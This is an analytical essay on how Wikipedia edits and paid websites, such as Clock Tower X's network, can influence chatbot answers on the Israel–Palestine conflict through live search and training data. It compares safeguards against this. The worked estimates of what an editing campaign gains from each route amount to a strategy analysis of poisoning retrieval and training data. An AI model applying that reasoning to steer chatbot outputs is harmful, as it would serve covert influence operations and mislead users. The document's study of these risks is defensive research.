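A dispute about Russian propaganda also raised the question of whether chatbots get claims from training data or live search. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. The network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. NewsGuard suggested that the network's operators were flooding the web so that the claims would enter training data or search indexes.

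In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested another explanation, that chatbots cite these sites when a search finds few reliable pages on the subject. On 22 April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Three prompts concerned false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. The other ten were narrower, and five of those came from NewsGuard.

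Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. All 34 answered the narrow prompts. If the three broad prompts had produced links at the same rate, about ten of their 96 answers would have included one. The researchers concluded that gaps in search results explain the links better than deliberate manipulation of the models does.

That conclusion is persuasive for the links, because a working link to a Pravda page is good evidence that the chatbot retrieved it. It is less persuasive for the false claims, because only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support one. At least 17 of the 21 false answers must therefore have had some other basis. Gemini produced 14 of the 21, while nearly all the links came from Copilot. Gemini could have drawn on its training data, on other websites, or on the false premise in the prompt.

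The pattern across prompts doesn't rule out training either. The researchers expected successful manipulation of the training data to affect many kinds of prompts. But planted text has the most effect when little other text covers the same point, so its influence would also appear mainly on narrow questions. Repeating the prompts with search switched off would have separated the two explanations much better. The researchers call their study preliminary and acknowledge that they can't rule out invented answers.

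### Gaps on Israel–Palestine subjects

The propaganda study didn't cover the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, so we can only infer whether similar gaps exist on that topic. A general question about the October 7 attacks is unlikely to involve one, because thousands of news reports, official documents and encyclopedia articles describe the attacks. A question about a small West Bank village or a little-known charity is much more likely to.

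Even a heavily covered subject can have details that few sources cover. The war in Ukraine is one of the most reported events of the decade, but narrow questions about supposed biological laboratories there led chatbots to Pravda sites. Coverage could be similarly thin on the death toll of one minor airstrike in Gaza or the actions of a particular commander on October 7. It could also be thin for a short time after a new attack, before reporters have checked the first claims, or for longer in a language with fewer news sources.

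When few other pages cover a topic, a chatbot has little to compare with the live Wikipedia article, and its model is unlikely to have learned a strong answer in training. Both make the model more likely to follow the article. A false edit to an obscure article may therefore change the chatbot's answers more than a false edit to the October 7 article would, although few people will ask about the obscure topic.

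### A test of "blockaded"

The ADL has counted edits on the conflict, and FDD has counted citations in answers about it, but neither count links a particular edit to a particular answer. A test of the word "blockaded" under four conditions could do so. The first two conditions use a chatbot normally, and the other two switch search off and give the same model a saved revision of the October 7 article.

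| Condition | What the model reads | Possible sources of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | only the question | weights |
| Search on | whatever the search retrieves | weights, Wikipedia, news reports and other pages |
| Revision with "blockaded" | one saved article | weights and the article |
| Revision without it | the same article with that word removed | weights and any other mention of the blockade in the article |

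The researchers would ask a neutral question, such as "What happened in southern Israel on 7 October 2023?", in a new chat each time. They would paste in the saved text instead of linking to it, so that the model couldn't fetch a newer revision, and keep the instructions identical for both revisions. They would decide beforehand whether phrases such as "under blockade" count.

One answer per condition would be nearly useless, because chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) put 28 prompts about the war in Ukraine to three chatbots four times each in October 2023. Some chatbots' answers to the same prompt differed in accuracy between runs in more than half of cases. Newer chatbots seem more consistent, but their wording still varies.

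Suppose the word appears in 20% of answers with search off, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50% with search on. A common formula for the number of answers needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.2 and *p*₂ is 0.5. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is

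*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.25) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 35.7

so each condition needs about 36 answers, or 144 for all four. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 39, so 40 would be a sensible minimum. These numbers apply to one question and one chatbot. To say anything about chatbots in general, the researchers would need to repeat the test with several questions and products.

Comparing the two saved revisions would show how the word "blockaded" in the article affects the answers, because everything else the model reads is the same. If 55% of answers used the word with one revision and 22% with the other, its presence in the article would account for the 33-point difference. The search-off condition would show how often the model uses the word without reading any page. This condition would be most informative for a model whose data cutoff is before February 2026, since that model couldn't have been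 trained on the edit that added the word.

The main confound in comparing answers with search on and search off is that news reports also call Gaza "blockaded", so a rise from 20% to 50% could come entirely from them. To isolate Wikipedia's contribution, the researchers would need the full text of the retrieved pages. They could then give that text to the model twice, changing only the word in the Wikipedia article.

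## What an editing campaign gains from each route: a worked estimate

No published test has traced one Wikipedia edit into the wording of a commercial chatbot's answers, so anyone who wants to know how many answers an edit affects has to estimate the number. Take one disputed wording in one article, such as "blockaded" in the article on the October 7 attacks. On the live route, the number of answers that contain it is

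live answers = *Q* × *s* × *r* × *c* × *T*

On the training route, the number of extra answers that contain it is

training answers = *k* × *Q* × (1 − *s*) × *e* × *U*

Every value in the table is assumed, and measurements exist for only a few of them.

| Input | Assumed value | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*: questions a day on the article's subject | 10,000 | none published |
| *s*: share answered with search | 60% | Gemini searched for 54% of a set of English questions about Iran |
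| *r*: share of searched answers that retrieve the article | 30% | chatbots cited English Wikipedia in at most 9% of answers about daily news, but about once per answer in FDD's study of conflicts |
| *c*: chance that the answer then contains the wording | 50% | none |
| *T*: days the wording is visible to search tools | 210 | "blockaded" stood for more than seven months |
| *k*: chance that a snapshot captures the wording | *T*/30, up to 100% | follows from monthly snapshots |
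| *e*: rise in the chance of the wording due to training | 2 percentage points | none for a commercial chatbot |
| *U*: days the trained model is in use | 540 | Claude 3 Opus was in service for 22 months |

### The two totals

Chatbots answer 6,000 of the 10,000 daily questions with search. The search retrieves the article for 1,800 of them, and 900 of the resulting answers contain the disputed wording. At 900 answers a day, an error that is available to search tools for five hours gets into about 190 answers, while a wording that stands for 210 days gets into 189,000.

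Because the inputs are multiplied together, an error in one guess changes the total by the same factor. If the article turned up for 3% of searched questions instead of 30%, the daily figure would fall from 900 to 90.

The model answers the other 4,000 questions from its weights alone. Suppose training on the edited article raises the chance that an answer uses the wording by 2 percentage points, say from 27% to 29%. That adds 80 such answers a day, or 43,200 over the 540 days the model is in use.

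An edit produces the 43,200 answers only if a snapshot captures its wording. An edit that lasts 42 minutes, as the false report of Sam Altman's death did, has about a 1 in 1,029 chance of being in a snapshot taken at a random moment in a 30-day month. The expected yield is therefore about 42 answers (43,200 ÷ 1,029). That is an average over many such edits. About one in a thousand would produce all 43,200 answers through training, and the rest would produce none.

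| Time visible | Live answers | Expected training answers |
|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes | 26 | 42 |
| 5 hours | 188 | 300 |
| 30 days | 27,000 | 43,200 |
| 48 days | 43,200 | 43,200 |
| 210 days | 189,000 | 43,200 |

With these inputs, wording that lasts less than 48 days reaches more answers on average through training than through live retrieval, because a single capture affects answers for a year and a half. After 30 days the capture is certain and the training total stops rising, while live retrieval keeps adding 900 answers a day.

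The top rows probably overstate the gain from training. An effect of 2 points is a high estimate for an edit that survived 42 minutes, since a developer who also uses web crawls would have many copies of the article without it. The bottom row may understate the gain, because wording that stands for seven months appears in repeated crawls, and the repetition could raise *e*, which the table holds fixed.

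### Where the routes break even

For the wording that stands for 210 days, the two routes give the same total when

4,000 × *e* × 540 = 189,000

which makes *e* 8.75 percentage points. Training would have to raise the use of "blockaded" from 27% of answers to almost 36%, and no experiment has shown a single Wikipedia article doing that on a heavily covered subject.

This comparison somewhat favors live retrieval, though, because the live formula counts every answer that contains the wording, including those that would have contained it anyway because a news report used it, while the training formula counts only the increase. In the earlier example of the two saved revisions, the word's presence in the article accounted for 33 points. At that rate, the edit is responsible for 594 answers a day instead of 900, which lowers the break-even effect to about 5.8 points.

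Training can also affect answers that use search, because the same weights generate them. If the 2-point rise applied in full to all 10,000 questions, the training total would be 108,000. With both adjustments, the two routes have equal totals when the training effect is about 2.3 points. Live retrieval still looks like the larger source for a long-lasting wording, but by a smaller margin than in the first calculation.

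How often chatbots search matters even more. Here are the original formulas with three different values of *s*:

| Share answered with search | Live answers over 210 days | Training answers at 2 points | Break-even effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63,000 | 86,400 | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 189,000 | 43,200 | 8.75 points |
| 90% | 283,500 | 10,800 | 52.5 points |

The two routes' totals are equal when chatbots run a search for about 26% of questions. The search rate may well be lower for questions about the history of Zionism, which a model can answer fluently without looking anything up, and is probably much higher for questions about this week's fighting.

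A surge of news changes the live total much more than the training total. Suppose questions rise tenfold to 100,000 a day for three days, chatbots search the web to answer 90% of them, and everything else stays the same. The wording would appear in 13,500 live answers a day. But chatbots seem to rely on news outlets more than on Wikipedia for breaking events, so the article's share of searches would probably fall. If it fell from 30% to 9%, the wording would appear in 4,050 live answers a day, still more than four times the usual number.

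Editors also watch an article more closely when it is in the news. If they removed an error after half an hour instead of five hours, it would reach about 84 answers even at the higher rate, compared with 188 in a quiet week. Through the training route, a three-day surge would add only about 360 answers with the wording to the 43,200 that a model already in use would otherwise give.

### What each route rewards

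An editing campaign gains most from the live route when it controls an article's opening sentences while many people are asking about the subject. The opening is the part most likely to reach the model, so *c* is highest there, and a news peak raises *Q*. Both sides of the conflict therefore have a reason to fight hardest over the first line of a few famous articles during news peaks, when the facts are least settled.

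How long an edit survives matters much more than speed, however. If editors hold a formal discussion and settle on a sentence that then stands for a year, the assumed inputs give 328,500 live answers, about as many as 1,750 separate five-hour edits. A campaign therefore gains more from reaching agreement on the talk page. A group that argues from good sources there has earned the result, but one that secretly recruits people to join the discussion gets the same number of answers. The estimate is also the same whether the sentence is true or false.

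In the training route, too, an edit has to stay up, but only until the page is captured. After that, its influence depends on how many other sources repeat the claim. An organisation that can influence many publications therefore has more to gain from training than one whose members only edit Wikipedia.

Edits also take longer to affect chatbot answers through pretraining than through live retrieval. New models come out roughly 2 to 11 months after their last training text, so pretraining can't help a campaign influence a vote next month, but it might help one change how people describe the conflict in 2028.

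The estimate is different for an obscure article, such as one about a hypothetical West Bank village that five people a day ask about. With so few other pages to read, a chatbot might retrieve the Wikipedia article for 90% of searched questions and repeat its wording in 90% of those answers. That gives about 510 live answers in 210 days. Training might raise the chance of the wording by 50 points, because the model has little else to learn from, and this would add about 540 answers. The two routes yield nearly the same number of answers, and both totals are tiny compared with those for the October 7 article. But the people who asked about the village would get the disputed version nearly every time.

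### What a campaign stands to lose

An account needs 500 edits before it can change these articles. If someone made those edits just to add one false statement that lasted five hours, and administrators then banned the account, the campaign would have gained 188 live answers, or about one for every three edits. That low return helps explain why the lasting disputes involve patient editors who mostly keep to the rules.

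Once a pretraining snapshot has captured a wording, a revert ends only the gain from live retrieval. A ban leaves the editor's text in place, but if the editor had made tens of thousands of edits, the campaign loses the ability to defend that text and to win the next argument. For some groups this is a serious loss, because such editors take years to replace.

Individuals can face the most serious harms, such as the death threats that Tech for Palestine reports. A volunteer who risks such harms gains nothing personally from a chatbot's wording. An organisation that recruits volunteers bears much less of the risk than they do.

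Publicity can also reduce what a campaign gains, by bringing new editors to an article or prompting chatbot companies to look at a source. But it can hurt the critics too, because each news report about the dispute over "blockaded" repeats the word in text that a later model may train on.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The best-documented attempt to influence chatbots on this conflict uses purpose-built websites instead of Wikipedia edits. It is run by Clock Tower X, a US consultancy led by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's campaign manager for part of the 2020 race. The public relations trade publication O'Dwyer's (2025) reported that the firm signed a four-month, $6 million agreement on 27 August 2025 to work for Israel through the advertising group Havas. The work is public because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work for foreign governments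 to register and disclose it.

The contract, quoted in Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025), promises "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Its stated purpose is to combat antisemitism in the United States. Chatbots are only one of its targets. At least 80% of the content was to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and the paid campaigns were to reach 50 million impressions a month.

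The clause doesn't specify pretraining or live retrieval. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine published by the Quincy Institute, linked it to the web text that models train on. But the contract also pays for monthly search engine optimisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. A higher search ranking helps with live retrieval.

The journalist Jack Poulson reported in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that a December 2025 filing raised the budget to $9 million. Clock Tower X (2026), in a filing dated 7 June 2026, listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million each from April to October, a total of $31.5 million. The filing repeats the aim of combating antisemitism, lists every payment as "Digital Advertising" and doesn't mention AI.

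*The Eighth Front*, from the Quincy Institute, puts the total at $46.5 million over one year. The institute, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, strongly criticises the campaign. Tech for Palestine calls the deal "a $46.5M contract to make AI chatbots more pro-Israel", which overstates what the documents support. By the Quincy Institute's count, more than $6 million went to SparkFire, a chatbot company that ran a mass texting campaign, and just under $5 million went to a firm led by the Republican strategist Mike Shields. The Intercept (2026) also found that both received millions. Some of the texts linked to Clock Tower X's websites, so the spending on people and on chatbots overlaps, and nobody has published a figure for the chatbot work alone.

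Clock Tower X has built at least 11 websites, with names such as Allyvia, Fact Signal and Justorium. Each carries a notice that the firm distributes the material on Israel's behalf. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the sites were meant to affect search results and chatbots. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said the sites corrected false claims spread by Iran.

Most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which argues that they are written for chatbots. They still follow the news, and published hundreds of pages in the weeks after the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) describes material that presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader as the inevitable result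 of a conflict Iran had begun in 1979. The work continued through the summer, and the Justice Department's FARA register lists 16 filings of campaign material for July 2026 alone.

None of these accounts reports that Clock Tower X edited Wikipedia. The closest connection is an article published on Justorium on 2 January 2026, which argued that Wikipedia's coverage of Israel and Gaza showed "signs of coordinated bias and manipulation". Poulson considers it part of an attempt to force changes to Wikipedia's article on genocide in Gaza. If so, the method was to pressure Wikipedia's editors from outside.

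### Whether the websites reach the answers

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from the sites, but declined to publish data. An Axios reporter asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). The Washington Examiner also tried to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the sites, and none did. Anthropic told the newspaper that it reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to make such cases rarer.

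Drop Site News had more success. *Israel funded $46.5M campaign to influence AI responses on Gaza war* (Gökmen, 2026), written for Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency, summarises Drop Site's findings. Perplexity cited Allyvia when asked about US military cooperation with Israel, and Copilot cited other sites in the network.

These results are compatible because the products search in different ways and a few prompts provide little information about how often a citation appears. One citation shows only that citations are possible, and if a reporter tries 20 prompts and finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

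Under the live formula, a new website reaches far fewer answers than Wikipedia. If chatbots retrieve a Clock Tower X page for 0.1% of searched questions on a subject and use its wording half the time, that wording would appear in three answers a day at 10,000 questions a day, compared with 900 for the Wikipedia article. The websites' one advantage is that volunteers can't revert them, whereas text on Wikipedia has to be accepted by other editors.

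Drop Site also found that Common Crawl, whose archives many developers use for training, had visited ten of the sites hundreds of times between January and June 2026. Gökmen writes that the content has therefore entered training datasets, but developers may discard most crawled pages before training, as Olmo 3's developers did. It is not known whether any commercial model trained on these pages.

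Hervé Letoqueux, who runs the counter-disinformation organisation Check First, thinks the sites could be effective because they are moderate in tone and cite sources. A chatbot that tries to present both sides when asked whether Israel is committing genocide needs a statement of Israel's position, and the sites provide one. This is plausible, though official Israeli statements and ordinary news reports also provide one.

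Israel has paid for at least one similar project. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, a contractor called Piro produces articles through Israel's government advertising agency. An April 2026 invoice put the cost of developing the project at $900,000. DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network and concluded that the network was almost certainly built to influence language models.

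Disclosure law makes the Israeli contracts unusually visible. Volunteers who edit for a cause, on either side, leave no comparable financial records, so we can't use these records to tell which side tries harder to influence chatbots.

### How far other sources dilute an edit

Sceptics can accept all of this evidence about intentions and still doubt that one edit matters. Their best argument is that the 2-point training effect is too large. In the imaginary collection of 2,000 passages about Gaza, 27% contain "blockaded". If an editor adds the word to one more passage, and the model learns the average, its chance of using the word rises by 0.05 points. The training total then falls from 43,200 to 1,080. In a collection 100 times larger, it falls to about 11.

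A 2-point rise would require changing 40 passages in the small collection and 4,000 in the large one. The break-even effect of 8.75 points would require changing 175 and 17,500, respectively. Wikipedia has perhaps a few dozen prominent articles where the phrase would fit naturally, so on this reasoning an editing campaign can't reach either level without help from other publishers.

The calculation treats every passage as equal, which probably understates Wikipedia's influence. Some developers give its text extra weight, other sites copy it, and journalists consult it, so one edit can end up in many passages. These advantages might multiply an edit's effect by ten or even a hundred, but are less likely to multiply it by the 4,000 needed in the larger collection.

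Dilution is much weaker on the live route, where the edited article competes with a handful of other pages instead of everything the developer collected for pretraining. If those pages weakened the edit's effect by 34%, as related pages did for GPT-4o in the *ClashEval* experiments, the 900 daily answers would fall to about 590. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew makes the search software that Clock Tower X uses, told Axios that clients can't persuade AI systems directly but can make their information more likely to be retrieved. He sells that service, but this estimate supports his claim.

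Readers may also see a disputed word in an answer without changing their minds. The Quincy Institute estimates that Israel has spent more than $1 billion on public diplomacy since October 2023, yet Gallup found in 2026 that more Americans sympathised with the Palestinians than with the Israelis. The war surely moved opinion more than any campaign did, so the poll can't measure what the spending achieved. Still, the result suggests that 189,000 answers with one contested adjective are worth less to a campaign than they might seem.

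## How errors are corrected on each route, and which safeguards help

When editors fix a Wikipedia article, search-based answers can reflect the fix within hours or days, once search indexes and caches refresh. Google's panel dropped Sam Altman's false death date within 5 hours and 38 minutes of the first revert. An answer from a model's weights stays the same until the developer changes or replaces the model.

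Models are usually released 2 to 11 months after the date of their last training text. If editors removed "blockaded" from the October 7 article at the end of October 2026, the first models trained on the new wording would come out between about the end of December 2026 and the end of September 2027. People could keep using older models long after that.

The new models would also learn from old copies of the article. If a developer used one web crawl a month from November 2023 to October 2026, and the word first appeared in the February 2026 crawl, nine of the 36 crawls would contain it (25%). Another year of crawls without it would only lower that share to nine in 48 (19%). Removing duplicates can speed up the correction, because software like Olmo 3's keeps the newest page in each group of near-identical ones.

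A company that doesn't want to wait for a new model can have its chatbot search the web, train the existing model further, or edit the weights directly.

### Half a million changed facts

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, using a test called WikiBigEdit. They built it from Wikidata, whose entries are three-part statements such as "Norway, capital, Oslo". They compared copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024, collected the statements that editors had added or changed, and used a language model to turn them into questions and answers.

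The result was 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches. The researchers gave the batches one at a time to five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. Before any update, the models failed about 82% of the questions.

| Method | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT | the particular weights tied to a fact | accuracy collapsed within a few hundred updates |
| WISE | separate copies of some weights | accuracy fell back to its starting level within 10,000 updates |
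| Further training | a small set of added weights | worked for about 100,000 updates, then declined |
| Further training with merging | the same, but blends each new set with the earlier ones | slower at first, best of the weight-based methods after about 100,000 |
| Retrieval | no weights | almost perfect on the original questions |

Retrieval's score should be discounted somewhat because the test was easier than finding one sentence in a long article, which a chatbot may have to do. The researchers stored the test questions and their answers in a searchable memory, and the software gave the model the two entries that best matched each question. Accuracy fell to 78.64% when the researchers reworded the questions, and to 66.16% when they phrased them in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.

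Retrieval also did little for questions that required two updated facts, such as which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. The software found both facts only 10% of the time. Accuracy on older batches declined as the memory filled with newer ones. Retrieval at most doubled the time taken to answer.

Editing a model's weights might fix a single error, such as a false death date, because the methods Thede and colleagues tested failed only after many updates. But the researchers counted more than 100,000 changed facts in some months, so a company couldn't keep a model current this way. Larger commercial models may handle repeated updates better than the ones they tested.

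This work provides little evidence about contested wording. The researchers discarded any fact with more than one answer, which would exclude the three competing death tolls for the 2008–09 Gaza war. Wikidata also doesn't usually store descriptions like "blockaded". A developer who wanted to change how a model frames Gaza would first have to decide what the right framing was, then change the model's behaviour across many questions.

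### Waiting a day before using a revision

A chatbot company could set its software to use only revisions that have stood for 24 hours. This would have kept out the hoax about Altman, which lasted 42 minutes, and the edit saying that the October 7 attackers "broke out" of Gaza, which another editor reverted within hours. It would not have kept out the word "blockaded", which stood for more than seven months.

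A one-day delay usually makes little difference to casualty figures. Between July 2024 and October 2025, the Gaza Health Ministry's count rose by an average of 62 deaths a day, so by October 2025 a day-old figure would be about 0.1% too low. The delay matters much more on the first day of a war, when the article may not have existed 24 hours earlier.

The rule also delays corrections. An error that stands for 30 hours enters answers at hour 24 and stays in them until hour 54, a day after editors removed it. A company could exempt reverts from the wait, but that would also exempt edits that restore old disputed wording.

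A busy article may have no eligible revision. If somebody edits a page every hour, no version lasts a day, and the chatbot would have to keep using text from before the burst of editing. Applying the rule to each sentence instead of the whole page would solve this, but it would sometimes combine sentences that never appeared together in any version of the article.

### Requiring independent sources to agree

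Requiring the chatbot to confirm a claim in a second, independent source would have stopped the Altman hoax as well, because no reliable news outlet was reporting his death. It would also catch a false starting date for the 2008–09 war.

It works poorly for death tolls. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, B'Tselem and the Israeli military published different totals for that war, so a strict rule would leave the chatbot with no number to give. Reporting the range with its sources is better. The word "blockaded" would pass, since many news organisations use it independently of Wikipedia.

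It is hard to establish that two sources are independent, because websites copy Wikipedia and journalists consult it. Suppose a page has a 2% chance of containing a false claim. Two independent pages would both contain it 0.04% of the time. If the second page copies the first in half of all cases, that chance rises to about 1%, so checking the second page removes only about half of the risk instead of nearly all of it.

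The rule causes the most problems where sources are scarce. A chatbot asked about a small West Bank village might find only the Wikipedia article, and would have to refuse a question that the article answers correctly. Agreement among sources also doesn't show what an article has left out, such as the 17,000 characters missing from the "Gaza war" page.

### Showing the revision date

Showing the date and time of the revision, with a link to that exact version, makes an answer easier to check, though it doesn't keep errors out. Someone who saw that the claim of Altman's death came from a revision saved 20 minutes earlier would have had a reason to doubt it. Readers could also see how old a casualty figure might be.

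The date of an article's latest revision can mislead readers about a disputed word. Editors change the October 7 article so often that its latest revision may be from this morning, even though "blockaded" has been there for months. Software could use the page history to show when the word was added and whether anyone has removed it since. That would be much more useful, but few people are likely to look at it.

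Showing which revision of an article an answer came from doesn't work on the training route, because the model's wording can't be traced to a particular revision. The most a company can show is the model's data cutoff.

### Attributing contested terms

Attribution is the only safeguard here that directly addresses wording that stays in an article for months. A chatbot could describe what Israel and Egypt restricted and say who calls it a blockade, instead of repeating "blockaded". A model can learn to do this in post-training, so it would affect answers from both routes.

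AI companies already ask their models to do something similar. In the Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, OpenAI tells its models to describe significant viewpoints fairly, particularly those with support from reliable sources. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. xAI told Grok 4, in instructions published in 2025, to find sources representing all parties on current events and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased.

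These are statements of intent, and they help only if the model recognises that a word is contested. "Blockaded" is less obviously contested than "genocide", because many reporters use "blockaded" as a plain description.

People can also disagree about attribution itself. The ADL objects to the word "reportedly" in Wikipedia's account of sexual violence on October 7, but wants more hedging of the claim that Zionists achieved their aims "through colonization". Both positions may be right, but a chatbot needs a consistent standard for how much evidence it requires before stating a claim as fact, because hedging inconsistently is another way of taking sides.

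### Combining snapshots and reducing Wikipedia's weight

Developers could protect training data by comparing three snapshots of Wikipedia and keeping only sentences that appear in at least two. An error that stays up for 42 minutes has about a 1 in 1,029 chance of being in a given monthly snapshot. If the edits and snapshots were unrelated, its chance of being in two of the three would be about 1 in 350,000.

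The same rule favours whichever version of disputed wording is in the article more often. If "reportedly" is in an article 80% of the time, it has about a 90% chance of being in at least two of three snapshots. Training on all three copies would preserve the 80–20 mixture on average. The rule would also discard running death tolls, because the number changes every month and no version of the sentence appears twice.

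Giving disputed articles less weight would affect long-lived wording, but only slightly. In the earlier example, 540 of the 1,800 passages from other websites and all 200 passages from Wikipedia and its copies described Gaza as "blockaded", which is 37% of the total. Halving the weight of those 200 lowers the share to 34%, and removing them lowers it to 30%, because the news reports remain. If half of the 200 are copies on other sites and the developer removes only Wikipedia's own pages, the share is also 34%.

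A developer that reduced Wikipedia's weight would lose well-sourced dates, names and casualty counts along with the disputed adjectives. On little-known subjects, Wikipedia may be the model's best source, and reducing its weight would give more influence to whatever else is online, including campaign websites.

### What campaigners ask of AI companies

The ADL made its broadest demands in 2025. It advised companies to cite original sources such as Reuters instead of Wikipedia, warn users about bias when they did cite Wikipedia, and reconsider training on it until the site dealt with the problem. It also asked them to exclude contentious topics, and articles with a tag saying that editors dispute their neutrality, unless the companies could verify the content.

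The ADL's October 2026 requests are narrower. According to Stub, it wants search and AI companies to disclose when an answer comes from Wikipedia, consider adding caveats on contested topics, and update their indexes after documented corrections. Israel National News reported that the ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, also said the companies should "stop presenting contested framing as settled fact".

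Disclosure takes little effort and would help readers whatever they think of the ADL. Faster index updates would help with errors like the Altman hoax but do little for the ADL's own examples, which the ADL complains Wikipedia's editors never corrected. It therefore also wants the Wikimedia Foundation to audit articles that banned editors worked on heavily.

In her paper for Israel's INSS, Lir proposes that the Israeli state open a dialogue with AI companies about how they use Wikipedia. Where research shows systematic and persistent bias, she suggests asking the companies to label sensitive information from Wikipedia and present it beside academic, official and other encyclopedic sources. She also recommends a staged review of banned editors' past edits, limited to the subjects and periods their bans concerned. Software would help select the edits for people to judge.

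Requiring evidence before labelling is sensible, but Lir's plan treats Wikipedia's coverage as a strategic threat to Israel and would have the state support the research. A government that is a party to the conflict would then be helping to produce the evidence for labelling descriptions of that conflict. Lir calls for the research body to be independent, but AI companies would still have reason to want other evidence, as they would if Qatar or the Palestinian Authority made the same proposal.

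Tech for Palestine sees demands like these as the purpose of the campaign against Wikipedia. It says "The real target is AI" and accuses the US government and pro-Israel groups of using the ADL's research to gain influence over the encyclopedia. The ADL openly addresses recommendations to AI companies, but that does not show that the pressure has changed any chatbot's answers. Tech for Palestine's own diagram of the campaign marks some of its links as plans or inferred effects.

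The group is also pressing Jimmy Wales to leave the Wikimedia Foundation's board and disable his editing account, partly because he tried to change the "Gaza genocide" article, though only by arguing on its talk page.

The Wikimedia Foundation has mostly responded to the ADL by defending Wikipedia's existing processes. It first said the ADL's data did not support its conclusions, according to Jewish Insider. In a statement carried by ABC 17 News, the Foundation accused the ADL of continuing to "misrepresent" guidelines and enforcement that already dealt with the issues in the ADL's report.

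In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a working group on common standards for neutrality policies. *Anti-Israel, Pro-Hamas Bias at Wikipedia Continues Despite Widespread Criticism* (2025), a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, quotes Lir crediting the group to her earlier recommendations. The Foundation has also announced better detection of coordinated accounts and of banned users who return. The ADL replies that catching such accounts doesn't repair the articles. Leila Zia, the Foundation's head of research, lists the future of neutrality "in an AI-driven world" among the unresolved challenges.

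### Who decides which articles are disputed

Several of these safeguards need a list of disputed articles, and whoever controls the list gains some control over the answers. If AI companies excluded every article with a neutrality tag, as the ADL proposed in 2025, an editing campaign could get an article it disliked out of training data by keeping the tag on it, without having to win an argument about the text. The campaign's opponents would have an incentive to remove the tag, whether or not the article was neutral.

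Outside experts would bring knowledge that many volunteers lack, but someone has to choose them. The ADL suggests that the Foundation vet experts, who would then publish evaluations that editors could accept or reject. It points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when a small group of editors with medical expertise screened changes to contentious pages, but doctors agree more about a virus than historians do about Zionism. Lir's proposed review committee would include specialists in history, antisemitism, information warfare and AI ethics, but she doesn't list international law, which is central to the genocide dispute.

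The ADL would itself be a contested judge. Ynet noted that in 2024 Wikipedia's editors restricted its use as a source on Israel and the Palestinians, partly over claims that it conflates criticism of Israel with antisemitism. They still generally accept it on other subjects. Critics could fairly object that the editors were ruling on an organisation that accuses some of them of misconduct.

A company could use a mechanical test to flag articles, so that it doesn't have to choose someone to judge them. It could flag any article under the Arbitration Committee's special restrictions on the conflict, or any with many recent reverts. The first test would cover the whole topic regardless of which side wrote the text. The second would pick up new disputes sooner, but campaigners could trigger it by starting an edit war.

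Neither test can distinguish a biased article from a good one on a bitterly disputed subject. A flag therefore justifies only measures that do little harm when it is wrong, such as attributing a contested term or showing its age. It doesn't justify removing every flagged article from training.

### Turning to Grokipedia or news outlets

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, uses a language model instead of volunteers to write its articles. It opened with 885,279 articles, according to PPC Land (2025), a marketing trade publication. Lir praises Grokipedia's Zionism article but says the encyclopedia's development has stalled in recent months.

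Grokipedia isn't independent of Wikipedia. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), xAI built it partly by having its Grok model check and rewrite Wikipedia pages, and Grok also draws on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's framing could therefore survive the rewriting, and a later correction on Wikipedia wouldn't automatically reach the rewritten page. A chatbot that found the same claim in both encyclopedias might treat them as two independent sources.

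A hoaxer can't edit a Grokipedia article directly, which helps protect against vandalism. But a bias in Grok's weights could appear in thousands of articles at once. If another chatbot then retrieved those articles, it would pass on what Grok learned in training to its own users through search.

Correcting such a bias would depend on xAI. According to PPC Land, users could report errors to Grok at launch, but xAI hadn't explained how it decided on corrections. Wikipedia's process is slow and often hostile, but anyone can read the editors' arguments and see who made each change.

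Other developers may also be unable to train on Grokipedia. At launch, its settings disallowed eight AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Common Crawl, and marked its text as not for training. The settings neither granted nor refused permission to use the text in search-based answers.

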